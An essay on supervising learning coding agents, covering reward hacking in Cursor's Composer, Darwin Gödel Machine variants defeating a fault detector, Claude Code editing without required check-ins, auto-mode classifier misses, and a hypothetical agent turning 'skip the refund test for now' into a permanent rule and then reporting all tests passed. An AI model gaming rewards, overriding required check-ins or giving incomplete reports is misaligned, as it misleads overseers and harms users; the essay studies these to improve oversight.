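The refund agent learned from ratings, and coding agents can learn from similar signals. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, trains its coding model Composer on how users react to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can deploy a new version every five hours. RL, or reinforcement learning, adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026. Cursor had already used accepted and rejected suggestions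 to train Tab, its model for predicting a developer's next edit.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from use of the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights and tests the result before releasing it. In comparisons with real users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself and gives no sample sizes.

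Composer also learned to make broken requests to read files or run commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally threw out examples with broken requests, so these attempts did not count against the model. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

The second habit looked more like good behaviour. Composer began asking clarifying questions in place of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good edit earns +1, a bad edit earns −1, and a question earns 0. If the chance of a good edit is p, the average reward for editing is

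p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Asking is then the better choice whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.3, an edit earns −0.4 on average. A question may be what the developer needs if her request is unclear, but the model could benefit from asking even when the request was clear. The reward never penalised further questions, so the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

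A developer using Composer at the time had only her own sessions to go on, and might have thought it was becoming more careful. Cursor could see the pattern because it could compare editing rates across many users.

Automatic scores have the same weakness as users' reactions. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports that some of the system's variants scored well on a test for a known fault by defeating its detection method without fixing the fault.

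Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. That is plausible for habits that annoy people, such as broken requests and needless questions, but less convincing for habits that please them. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour, so an edit that looks right but causes a security problem a month later could still count as a success, as the refunds did.

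## What a single review can and cannot establish

Suppose the harness had asked the developer to approve Monday's pnpm note before saving it. She knows the project uses pnpm, so she reads the note and accepts it. This is a one-off review, in which she judges the change when the agent proposes it and does not revisit it.

Her approval establishes that the note is true today, that its wording is clear, and that nobody has slipped in a malicious instruction. If she is in charge of the project, her approval also settles the decision to use pnpm until someone with the same authority decides otherwise. But a quick reading of one line is weak evidence for predicting how the agent will behave with the note in six months.

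### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on a single review has three premises:

1. A review judges a change on the evidence available at the time.
2. The later effect of the change depends on the tasks the agent gets, the state of the project, the agent's other learned changes and the version of the model.
3. Any of these can alter without anyone proposing a new change to review.

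If all three are true, one approval doesn't justify confidence in the agent's later behaviour, though the note may still work perfectly for years.

One possible objection to the first premise is that a good reviewer looks ahead. Careful wording can make an approval last much longer, but only for the circumstances the reviewer thinks of. For example, the developer could foresee the trouble with the old npm subfolder and reword the note as "use pnpm wherever there is a pnpm lock file". That version would also stop applying if the project moved to Bun.

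There is direct evidence for the second premise. The list of failing Sphinx tests slowed the agent on an unrelated issue, and replays across model versions hint that newer models no longer need some old rules. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) compares the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which each agent edits its own code, with a version in which the initial agent makes all the edits. On SWE-bench, the share of the initial agent's attempts that produced a working agent fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the agents it was editing changed.

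The same paper found that, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, edits made by better agents did not raise scores more than edits made by worse ones. An agent's good record is therefore a poor reason to accept its next change without review.

The third premise can hold even in a team that reviews everything, because a review of one thing can miss its effect on another. The colleague who approves the move to Bun is looking at changes to the program, which don't include the pnpm note.

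### Where the objections succeed

The third premise is much weaker for a team that keeps all its rules in the repository and fixes the model version, because version control then records the date and author of every edit to a rule. But Claude Code's own notes and Codex's memories are stored outside the repository, and recording an edit doesn't show how it affects existing rules. For example, everyone can see the commit that moves the project to Bun, but that commit doesn't correct the note about pnpm.

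Fixing the model version doesn't guarantee steady behaviour. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that a coding agent with frozen weights can still change through the software around the model, so audits should track both. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but does not run it. Research cited by Zhou and colleagues offers some support, finding that the quality of the coding agent Qwen Code varied across 35 successive releases while the model stayed the same.

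Tests are a better answer because they run repeatedly. The script that rejects npm's lock file will still catch the mistake next year. The objection holds for any requirement that a developer can turn into such a check, but only because the check replaces a one-off review with a repeated one, as the argument recommends.

Many requirements have no test. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis by Bai and colleagues of 1,030 usable traces from seven agent frameworks. Bai and colleagues found 170 patches that passed the available functional tests but left out security protections, fixed the problem inadequately or introduced a vulnerability. Review by a language model didn't reliably catch these patches.

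A narrow, reversible change needs only a quick look. The pnpm note affects one kind of decision, and the developer can delete it in seconds, so it doesn't warrant an experiment. But deleting a rule doesn't undo what the agent did while following it, such as erasing records that the project should have kept. Zhou and colleagues also cite evidence that removing harmful skills may recover only part of the lost performance, because later skills have inherited their errors.

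Small risks also add up across reviews. As an illustration with invented numbers, if a project has 40 approved rules and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore about 55%.

Two rules can each be sensible alone but conflict when both apply. Forty rules form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. If each pair had an independent one in 1,000 chance of conflicting, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 54%. To rule out new conflicts, a reviewer considering the fortieth rule would have to compare it with the other 39, but she probably sees only the new line.

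Real mistakes cluster. A reviewer who misunderstands the build system might approve five bad rules about it. For the same average error rate, clustering makes a file more likely to have no wrong rules, but also more likely to have several.

Human colleagues learn all the time without anyone re-approving them, which is a good argument against demanding fresh approval every time an agent uses a note. But a team's trust in a colleague rests on more than one interview, because they keep seeing her work and can ask her why she did something. She will probably notice the move to Bun, and no supplier can replace her judgement overnight with a new version. Her bad habits also spread slowly, whereas a wrong fact in Copilot's shared memory can reach her colleagues' agents in their next sessions.

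The argument therefore requires some later source of evidence, such as a test, a comparison or ordinary attention to the agent's work, but it doesn't require people to keep approving the same line. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend treating approval as provisional, so that a team can revise or retire a change when new evidence arrives.

### Why a working patch doesn't show that the agent improved

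A reviewer may see a learned change alongside the work that prompted it. A pull request might contain both a bug fix and a new line in AGENTS.md, and if the fix works, it is tempting to approve both. Zhou and colleagues warn against this inference:

V(p_t; e_t) = 1 does not establish ΔJ_t > 0

Here p_t is the patch and e_t is the environment in which somebody checks it. V is the result of the check, which is 1 if the patch passed. As before, ΔJ_t is the agent's average gain in score from the change.

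The left side covers one patch, while the right side covers tasks that mostly haven't happened yet and will usually be done by a different version of the agent. The old agent, A_t, wrote the patch before the new line existed. The line can affect only A_{t+1}, which hasn't done any work yet, so even a perfect test of the patch can't measure the line's effect.

A tool that an agent builds and uses during the same task is a partial exception, because the changed agent then produces the patch. But the review still covers only one task, which the agent might have solved without the tool.

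### How an average gain can hide losses

Even a positive ΔJ_t can hide damage, as it would for the earlier edit that fixed two tasks and broke a third. For each task c, Zhou and colleagues compare the scores of the new and old agents under the same budget B:

d_t(c) = s(A_{t+1}, c; B) − s(A_t, c; B)

The acquisition rate G_t is the share of tasks on which the agent improved, and the regression rate R_t is the share on which it got worse:

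G_t = Pr[d_t(c) > 0]

R_t = Pr[d_t(c) < 0]

Suppose the old agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. With a new rule, it solves eight tasks that it used to fail and fails six that it used to solve, so G_t is 8%, R_t is 6%, and the new total is 62. A rule that gained two tasks and lost none would give the same total. If the six lost tasks all involve payments, a team would want to know before adopting the rule.

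The net gain of two may not be real either. Results changed on 14 tasks, and if each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to six would occur about four times in five. Some results would also have changed without the rule. For example, if an unchanged agent solved 28 of the 100 tasks only half the time, its results on about 14 of them would differ between two runs. Running both versions several times on every task would help separate real losses from this noise.

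### Better evidence

Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring a change's effect by comparison with a matched frozen agent, a copy that gets the same information, tools, budget and chances to repair its work but doesn't keep the change. Without one, a team that adds a rule in March and gets better results in April can't tell whether the improvement came from the rule, a new model or easier tasks.

Equal budgets matter because a search for improvements also gives the agent extra attempts. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which automatically evolved harnesses didn't consistently beat a simple search for better answers on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, when both had the same budget.

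The tasks used to build a change should also be separate from those used to choose among candidates, and the winner should be tested on a third set. Suppose a system tries 20 useless changes on the same 100 tasks, and each change flips the results of 14 tasks at random. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to solve about seven more tasks, but that gain should vanish on a fresh set. A random split may not be enough, because two bugs in one repository can share files and tests. Splitting by repository, date or type of defect is safer.

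The comparison also needs repeating. Zhou and colleagues write J_{i,t} for the agent's performance on task group i after stage t of its adaptation. Tracking one group across stages can show that the agent has lost an ability, and adding new groups can show whether its learning carries over. A major migration or a new model is a good reason to run the tests again.

### What tests across sessions have found

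*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding et al., 2026) comes close to this design. It has 204 tasks in 26 families, and every task starts in a fresh session. In one family, an agent learns a fact, then receives a correction, and later tasks test whether it uses the new version. The researchers run the later tasks with and without giving the agent access to what it stored, keeping the model, tools and instructions the same.

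Stored experience raised the agent Hermes's average score with all seven models tested, by between 0.13 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, the average gain was 0.13, but scores fell in six of the 26 task families, including the one about a corrected fact. Another agent, Agent-Zero, scored 0.08 lower overall when it could use its stored experience.

Xue and colleagues then made five changes to Hermes. The average gain rose from 0.13 to 0.15, which is less than the variation between runs. Scores again fell in six families, only one of which had fallen before. Changes that looked good separately also worked badly together. Saving procedures as ranked skills raised the gain on procedural tasks from 0.05 to 0.10 when it was the only change, but with all five changes that gain was −0.02. Chance may explain part of these small differences. In a smaller follow-up, however,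 removing a different change increased the gain, apparently because the agent then saved and reused more of its procedures.

The results also show why the comparison has to include the original agent. A change that made Hermes consult its memory before certain actions produced the largest overall gain from memory, 0.17. But the changed agent's average score with memory was only 0.55, compared with 0.66 for the original Hermes. The gain was larger because the changed agent did so badly without memory.

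PAST-Bench consists of artificial tasks, mostly the kind of work people give a personal assistant. Claude Code and Codex also gained from stored experience in all four task categories, but this doesn't show how they would do in a real repository. A language model graded the open-ended answers, and in a check of 48 samples, its score was within 0.25 of the human average for only 69% of them.

*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates the benefit of keeping old files and notes from the benefit of learning new lessons. Agents worked through long series of related tasks under three conditions. The first cleared everything before each task, the second kept the agent's state but turned off learning updates, and the third kept the state and allowed updates.

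Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, Hermes scored 66.1 out of 100 on tasks about facts and rules when everything was cleared, 68.4 when it kept its state, and 74.8 when it could also update that state. Prime Agent scored 61.7, 70.8 and 64.1 under the same three conditions, so most of its gain from keeping state was absent when it could also update it. Chen and colleagues call these contrasts descriptive because they have no estimate of the variation between runs and the budgets may not have been equal. A limited budget also kept them from running every agent on every series.

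An agent can also keep the same success rate while becoming cheaper or more expensive to run. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Eval*, gave five agents web and desktop tasks, repeated each one, and then switched to similar tasks. These are the average numbers of tokens, in thousands, for the easy tasks:

| Agent | First attempt | Third attempt | Second similar task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
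| GenericAgent | 199 | 64 | 140 | 95.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,119 | 898 | 96.7% |
| Hermes | 356 | 227 | 299 | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 100 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 115 | 158 | 85.0% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw had almost the same success rate, but on one task OpenClaw used 31.2 times as many tokens. GenericAgent used far fewer tokens with repetition, although the reduction was smaller on similar tasks. Codex used few tokens from the start and had less room to improve.

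Jiang and colleagues describe OpenClaw as hardly learning at all, because the typical change in its token use per task was close to zero. Yet its average token use fell by 41%, so a few tasks that had used many tokens must have used far fewer later. After three unrelated tasks, its typical token use on a similar task was 22% higher than at the start.

The agents in this comparison didn't run under equal conditions. Codex used a different model from the others, and three of the agents had a 15-minute time limit. The comparison also didn't include a version of each agent without memory, so some of the savings may come from other features, such as caching repeated text.

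### What the testing costs

In PAST-Bench, Hermes with MiniMax-M2.7 averaged 12,615 tokens and 70.5 seconds per task. At that rate, one pass through all 204 tasks takes about 2.6 million tokens and four hours if the tasks run one after another. Running them all three times with memory and three times without would take about a day. The version with the five changes used 2.5 times as many tokens per task.

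The cost is higher for an agent that tests every change to itself. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), the paper that introduced SICA, reports that each poor idea led to a long editing step and then an even more expensive benchmark run. Early ideas also influenced later ones, so results could vary a lot between runs. One successful run therefore doesn't show how the next will go, and repeating the process multiplies the cost.

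Testing a single rule may be affordable. Running 100 tasks three times with the rule and three times without it takes 600 sessions. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replays cost about 12 cents per session, so the total would be about $71. Those were small tasks in a personal repository, and fixing bugs in a large project would probably cost more. Somebody would also have to choose the tasks and check the results.

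Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how often the agent will use the rule. Zhou and colleagues spread the cost of producing and selecting a change over its N later uses:

average cost per use = C_evolve / N + C_use

C_evolve is the one-time cost, which here includes the test, and C_use is the cost of running the agent once. A $71 test adds about 10 cents to each session if 700 sessions use the rule, and about $10 if only seven do. The formula doesn't count the harm a bad rule could cause, so a rule about deleting customer data may be worth testing even if only seven sessions will use it.

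## How developers supervise coding agents in practice

A developer could find out whether the pnpm note had improved her agent by running a few hundred sessions with and without it. Developers describe doing something much more modest. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asking how they keep agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot under control. All but one used agents at least several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, but on separate teams.

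### Before, during and after a task

Much of the supervision happened before the agent started. Developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. When the agent kept misunderstanding the task, one developer wrote the crucial lines himself and let it do the rest.

The developers rarely watched the agent work. On production software they mostly gave it small tasks that took a minute or less, so there was little to watch. When they noticed something wrong, often because a run was taking unusually long, they found it hard to redirect the agent. One developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. That works when the prompt was the problem, but if a stale rule was the cause, the new session will load the same rule.

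The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several found the agent's code harder to understand than their own. They also had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

### Shortcuts in review

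To save time, some developers checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. When they knew too little to judge, they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer if they agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes.

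Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a workload that nobody could review in full. The study relies on 17 people's descriptions of their own habits, so it can't show how common each shortcut is or how often it leads to a missed bug.

The shortcuts are even weaker as checks on what an agent has learned. Tests pass whether the agent installs a library with npm or pnpm. If it has learned to change a test whenever the test disagrees with the code, passing tests may even hide the damage. One developer argued that people could ignore the source code entirely if they took full responsibility for the tests. That would protect against this habit, as long as the agent couldn't edit the tests.

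### Context files and memory in the interviews

One developer called his repository's instruction file "the most important asset" and said he was constantly improving it. This was unusual, as participants mostly controlled their agents through prompts. Some left the default settings alone. One used an agent that another team had set up and didn't know who had chosen its model, so he would have struggled to explain a change in its behaviour.

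The interviews provide little information about memory. The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after a task, but their interview guide has no question about what the agent keeps for the next one. One participant complained that agents forget important technical decisions within hours. The researchers recommend that agent builders display an agent's memory and let users correct what it has learned wrongly, but they don't describe any participant checking or deleting a saved note. The interviews took place before GitHub opened Copilot Memory to all paid plans, so some developers may have had few notes to check.

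### How closely people read permission prompts

Claude Code's manual mode asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

Users can approve nearly every command and still be paying attention. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do object to some things. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they can reject one without spotting a hidden danger.

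An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

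Many users also set up the agent to ask for permission less often. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. An allow rule extends a single approval to every later command that matches it, including ones the user hasn't thought of.

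Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that judges whether each action is safe and authorised. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August, so the company had an interest in this result. The classifier did slightly worse in an earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised, for example because the user had approved a similar one earlier.

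In the March design, the classifier does not check edits to files inside the project, because developers can review them later through version control. These files usually include AGENTS.md, so an agent could add a rule that affects every later session without a person or model checking it first. A person would then check the rule only during code review, if at all.

### Code review when output doubles

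In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

| Measure | Earlier | April 2026 |
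|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row is an increase of 2.09 times. AI use may not explain all of it, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. The researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised output by 1.46 times.

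The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. About half of all pull requests received only this silent approval. If reviewers treat changes to AGENTS.md the same way, they may approve a new rule with little scrutiny. He and colleagues don't report how reviewers treated those files.

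Among pull requests with the same author, month and size of change, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar pattern across 224 organisations. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request, and the gap in review rates between AI-written and other pull requests disappeared after weighting by contributor.

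Evidence on how much scrutiny AI-assisted pull requests receive is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those written by people. Both findings can be true, since a few long discussions can raise an average even if most pull requests get no comments.

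### What flat revert rates can show

If weaker review had let many more obvious bugs through, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) should have made up a larger share of pull requests. At this company, their share fell slightly. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they weren't disproportionately busy repairing AI's work.

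This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a stable share can hide a growing number of problems. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's reverts had risen to 1.4 times their earlier number and their total pull requests to 1.8 times. Reverts as a share of pull requests would therefore fall by about 22%, even though the company had more reverts.

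A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault and choose to undo the change. The revert rate is roughly

r = d × n

where d is the share of changes that are faulty and n is the chance that someone notices a faulty change and reverts it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of changes are faulty and people revert half of those. The revert rate is 2%. If weaker review doubles the share of faulty changes to 8%, and people now revert only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2%. Less human attention could plausibly push d up and n down at the same time.

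The merge rate has a similar weakness, because it depends on how strict reviewers are. If they become less strict, the rate can stay the same while the quality of the changes falls. He and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure captures production failures or code that has become harder to maintain.

Reverts are an even poorer guide to learned changes. Suppose a bad rule makes an agent write slightly clumsier code in 200 pull requests. Perhaps none of them is bad enough to revert, and reverting one would leave the rule in place unless the rule was part of the same change.

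### An agent that learns when to ask

If people can't pay attention to everything, an agent could try to learn which decisions a particular developer wants to see. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built to do this. The researchers first surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. The most common worries were subtle bugs that get past review (chosen by 13) and losing their own understanding of the code (chosen by 12). Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected came up.

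Hedwig has two kinds of rule. A hard constraint, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", is an executable check, like a hook. Softer guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code, goes into the model's context when it seems relevant. When a developer writes a rule, Hedwig classifies it and shows her the classification to confirm.

A separate classifier decides whether to interrupt her. It describes each proposed action with 13 numbers, including the size of the edit, whether it affects security, and how often she has approved or refused similar actions. It combines them into a score using logistic regression, which has the standard form

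p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of 13 numbers, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. In the demonstration, Hedwig carries out an action silently if p is above 0.90 and asks first if p is below 0.20. For values in between, it carries out the action and adds a line to the output for the developer to inspect later.

After each decision, Hedwig adjusts the weights. The usual rule for this kind of classifier is

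w ← w + η(y − p)x

where y is 1 if she approved and 0 if she refused, and η controls the size of the step. Suppose that w·x + b = −1.5, so p is 0.18 and Hedwig asks. If she approves, y − p is 0.82. If she refuses, it is −0.18. The approval therefore moves the weights more than four times as far as the refusal, because it was the more surprising answer. Hedwig saves the weights for each repository, so they carry over to later sessions.

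Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 edits in total. They trained it on 20 invented decisions, repeated three times, from either a cautious or a permissive developer. For comparison, they wrote the same preferences into a CLAUDE.md file for Claude Code. A language model judged which edits each developer would have wanted to approve:

| Developer | Agent | Check-ins | Needed check-ins made | Unneeded check-ins |
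|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | 0 | None needed | 0 |

Claude Code made two edits without asking, although its CLAUDE.md file explicitly required it to ask first. Hedwig asked about both, which supports having the harness enforce check-ins. The evidence that Hedwig learned from the developer is much weaker. Two people with opposite preferences got six and four check-ins, a difference that chance could easily produce. The test also involved no real developers and had only one run per condition, and Hedwig started with a training history that Claude Code lacked.

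### When the amount of supervision is learned

Hedwig learns how often to check in with the developer, so her supervision can drift like any other learned behaviour. It infers that she prefers fewer check-ins once she has approved at least 90% of its proposals, even if she approved them out of habit. The average Claude Code user approves 97% of permission prompts, and would be well above that threshold if she treated Hedwig's questions the same way.

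Mistakes of this kind are hard for Hedwig to unlearn because the developer no longer approves or refuses a type of action once Hedwig stops asking about it. Hedwig can still learn from failed tests and from her corrections, but only if a test covers the problem or she notices it.

Anthropic's tests also provide a good argument for Hedwig. Testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, so removing routine questions might help people concentrate on the rest. But even early in a session, they refused only about one dangerous command in six, so fewer prompts alone probably wouldn't be enough.

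Shukla and colleagues limit the learned part and keep it visible. The classifier can't override a hard constraint, and the model isn't given the weights. Hedwig still asks about some structural changes even when the developer has been permissive in the past. She can inspect its stored preferences and withdraw its freedom over one topic, such as changes to a public interface, without erasing the rest. A summary at the end of each session lists the actions Hedwig took without checking in, and separates the check-ins its rules triggered from those the model initiated.

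These controls let a developer tighten supervision again, but she first has to notice that it has become too loose. The weights may not help her notice. Shukla and colleagues explain that a positive shift in a weight pushes Hedwig towards acting without asking. Yet the weight on risky types of change rose by 0.24 for the cautious developer, who refused such changes, and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one. Either the explanation gives the wrong sign for this feature, or other weights offset the shift. A developer who looked only at that weight could easily misjudge what her agent had learned.

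### Research without the people who supervise

Hedwig's designers acknowledge that it needs a study with real users. Wang and colleagues see the same neglect of users across research on coding agents, and they respond to three objections.

Studies with people cost too much, so Wang and colleagues suggest collecting data from ordinary use and building simulated users. They also warn that today's simulated users tend to be too alike and too cooperative. That is a serious flaw for research on supervision, because a study whose simulated developers read every prompt carefully would miss the problem that Anthropic's testers revealed.

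Wang and colleagues also reject the view that researchers should improve agents' abilities first and leave human concerns to product teams. They argue that agents trained only to work alone won't become good collaborators by accident, and point to ChatGPT, which became useful to the public after its developers included human preferences in training. The example supports training on what people want, but Cursor's experience with Composer shows that a model can also learn unwanted behaviour from people's reactions.

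The last objection is that AI will soon take over coding, leaving no developers to study. Wang and colleagues expect people's effort to move from writing code to specifying and evaluating it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was already writing most of the code, and the load on each human reviewer had doubled. But the company had begun to approve some pull requests automatically after only an AI review.

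## What an audit trail must record and what it can explain

When nobody reads every change an agent makes, people often look for the reasons behind one only after something breaks. Suppose that on 14 September the refund test in an online shop's code keeps timing out because the payment company's test server is offline. The developer tells her agent, "Skip the refund test for now." The agent finishes the job and saves a rule to its memory: "Skip the refund test when running the test suite." The server comes back the next day. On 2 November, in a new session, the agent edits the refund code and introduces a bug that later refunds some customers twice. It runs every test except the refund test and reports that all tests pass.

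### Four kinds of record

A log of actions lists what the agent did. The developer can see in the trace of the November session that the agent's command left out the refund test. The command doesn't show why the agent skipped the test, or whether it had been doing so for weeks.

A version history records each change to a file, with its date and the account that made it. If the memory file is under version control, she can see that the rule dates from 14 September. But the history doesn't include the conversation that led to the rule or show whether the November session loaded the rule. Private notes are often kept outside version control, in which case she won't even have the date.

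With provenance, she could trace the rule back to the timeouts and to her own words, including "for now", which the agent left out of the rule. Provenance covers only the rule's origin, so it doesn't identify the later sessions that skipped the test.

An audit trail connects these records. She could trace the command on 2 November back to the rule, and the rule back to her remark. She could also find every other session that loaded the rule and check what else went out untested. Even then, she wouldn't know whether the agent would have skipped the test without the rule.

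### A sample entry

An entry for the refund rule might look like this:

| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Rule | R31: "Skip the refund test when running the test suite" |
| Triggering event | The refund test timed out three times while the payment test server was offline |
| Evidence | The three error messages, and the developer's words: "Skip the refund test for now" |
| Author | The agent |
| Approver | Nobody |
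| Scope | This repository, with no end date |
| Model version | Model A when written, model B from 5 October |
| Date adopted | 14 September |
| Sessions that loaded it | 61, each with its date and a link to its trace |
| Replaced by | R44 on 3 November: "Skip the refund test only if the payment test server is offline, and report that you skipped it" |

The developer said "for now" and the rule has no end date, so anyone who compared the evidence with the scope could have caught the mistake. That comparison needs her exact words, and a link to the September conversation won't supply them if the harness has since deleted the conversation. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that an agent may reuse a memory without its original sources. The survey *Always-On Agents* cites a test by Kwon in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but lost its source did worse than an empty memory,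 because nothing could correct it.

An audit trail needs to record a rule's author and its approver in separate fields. The developer agreed to skip one test on one day, and the agent turned that into a standing rule that she never saw. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a system in which experts correct an agent's work and approve new rules. The system stores who approved each rule, when, and which cases it was meant for. Aggarwal and Ghalaty's records of rules from code review also include some detail about each rule's origin.

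The audit trail must record the model version because a new model may respond differently to the same rule. If model A usually ignored a rule and model B followed it, the trouble began when model B replaced model A on 5 October, even though nobody edited the rule that day.

The audit trail must keep a rule's list of sessions after the rule is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes an audit that records which stored items were in the context each time and keeps their identifiers after the items have left memory. If deleting rule R31 also deleted its list, the developer would have no quick way to find the other 60 sessions.

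Anyone who finds a copy of R31, perhaps in a skill, can see from the last field that it is no longer valid. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace an agent's evidence, also recommends that a memory's record include any conflicts with other items. For R31, the conflicting item might be an instruction in AGENTS.md to run the full test suite before every commit.

### Loaded, consulted and caused

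The entry shows that 61 sessions loaded the rule, meaning that its text was in the context window. The harness can record this with certainty. The agent consulted the rule only if it took the text into account, and the rule caused the agent to skip the test only if the agent would otherwise have run it.

*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using the example of an agent that receives a memory about adding a delay between retries and later adds one. If the agent had already planned the delay, its earlier decision explains the edit, and the memory does not count as acted on. If it had only printed the code, the memory does count, even though a capable agent might have thought of the delay itself. Whether it would have done so is a separate question about influence.

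The trace may contain a sentence such as "Skipping the refund test, as instructed." This is good evidence that the agent consulted the rule, but it doesn't prove that the rule caused the skip. The agent might have skipped a slow test anyway and mentioned the rule because it was there. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) notes that one command can also combine several decisions with different origins. The choice of test runner might come from AGENTS.md, and the decision to skip the refund test from R31.

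To test for cause, the developer can repeat the November task several times with the rule and several times without it. *ConMem* (2026) likewise compares answers with and without a memory. Suppose that the agent skips the test in 90% of runs with the rule and 30% without it. Of 100 sessions with the rule, 90 would skip the test and about 30 would have done so anyway. If the rule never leads the agent to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, the share of skips that the rule caused is

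(0.90 − 0.30) / 0.90 = 0.67

So the rule probably caused the skip on 2 November, but there's a one in three chance it didn't. More runs would make the two rates more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the rule caused that particular skip.

Copies of a rule complicate the test, like the overlapping instructions that Chakrabarti described. *MemCredit* (2026) defines the credit of a memory m, given a set S of other memories, as

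Δ(S) = V(S ∪ {m}) − V(S)

V is normally a score for the outcome, but here it can be the chance that the agent skips the test. Suppose the agent has also copied R31 into a skill, and either copy alone raises the chance to 90%. Removing only R31 leaves the chance at 90%, so Δ is zero and the rule looks harmless. Removing both copies gives a Δ of 0.60.

The developer needs these experiments however closely she studies the logs. If all 61 sessions loaded R31, she has no sessions without it for comparison. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that, in systems that retrieve a fixed number of memories each time, the log can't determine the value of a memory that appears in every session. Even if some sessions hadn't loaded R31, they might have involved different work, such as editing the home page, where the refund test hardly matters.

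### What most memory research leaves out

*Always-On Agents*, published in June 2026, proposes five conditions for governing what an agent keeps. In terms of the refund rule, they are:

- Authority: the rule may affect an action only while somebody's current permission covers it. The developer's permission ended when the server came back.
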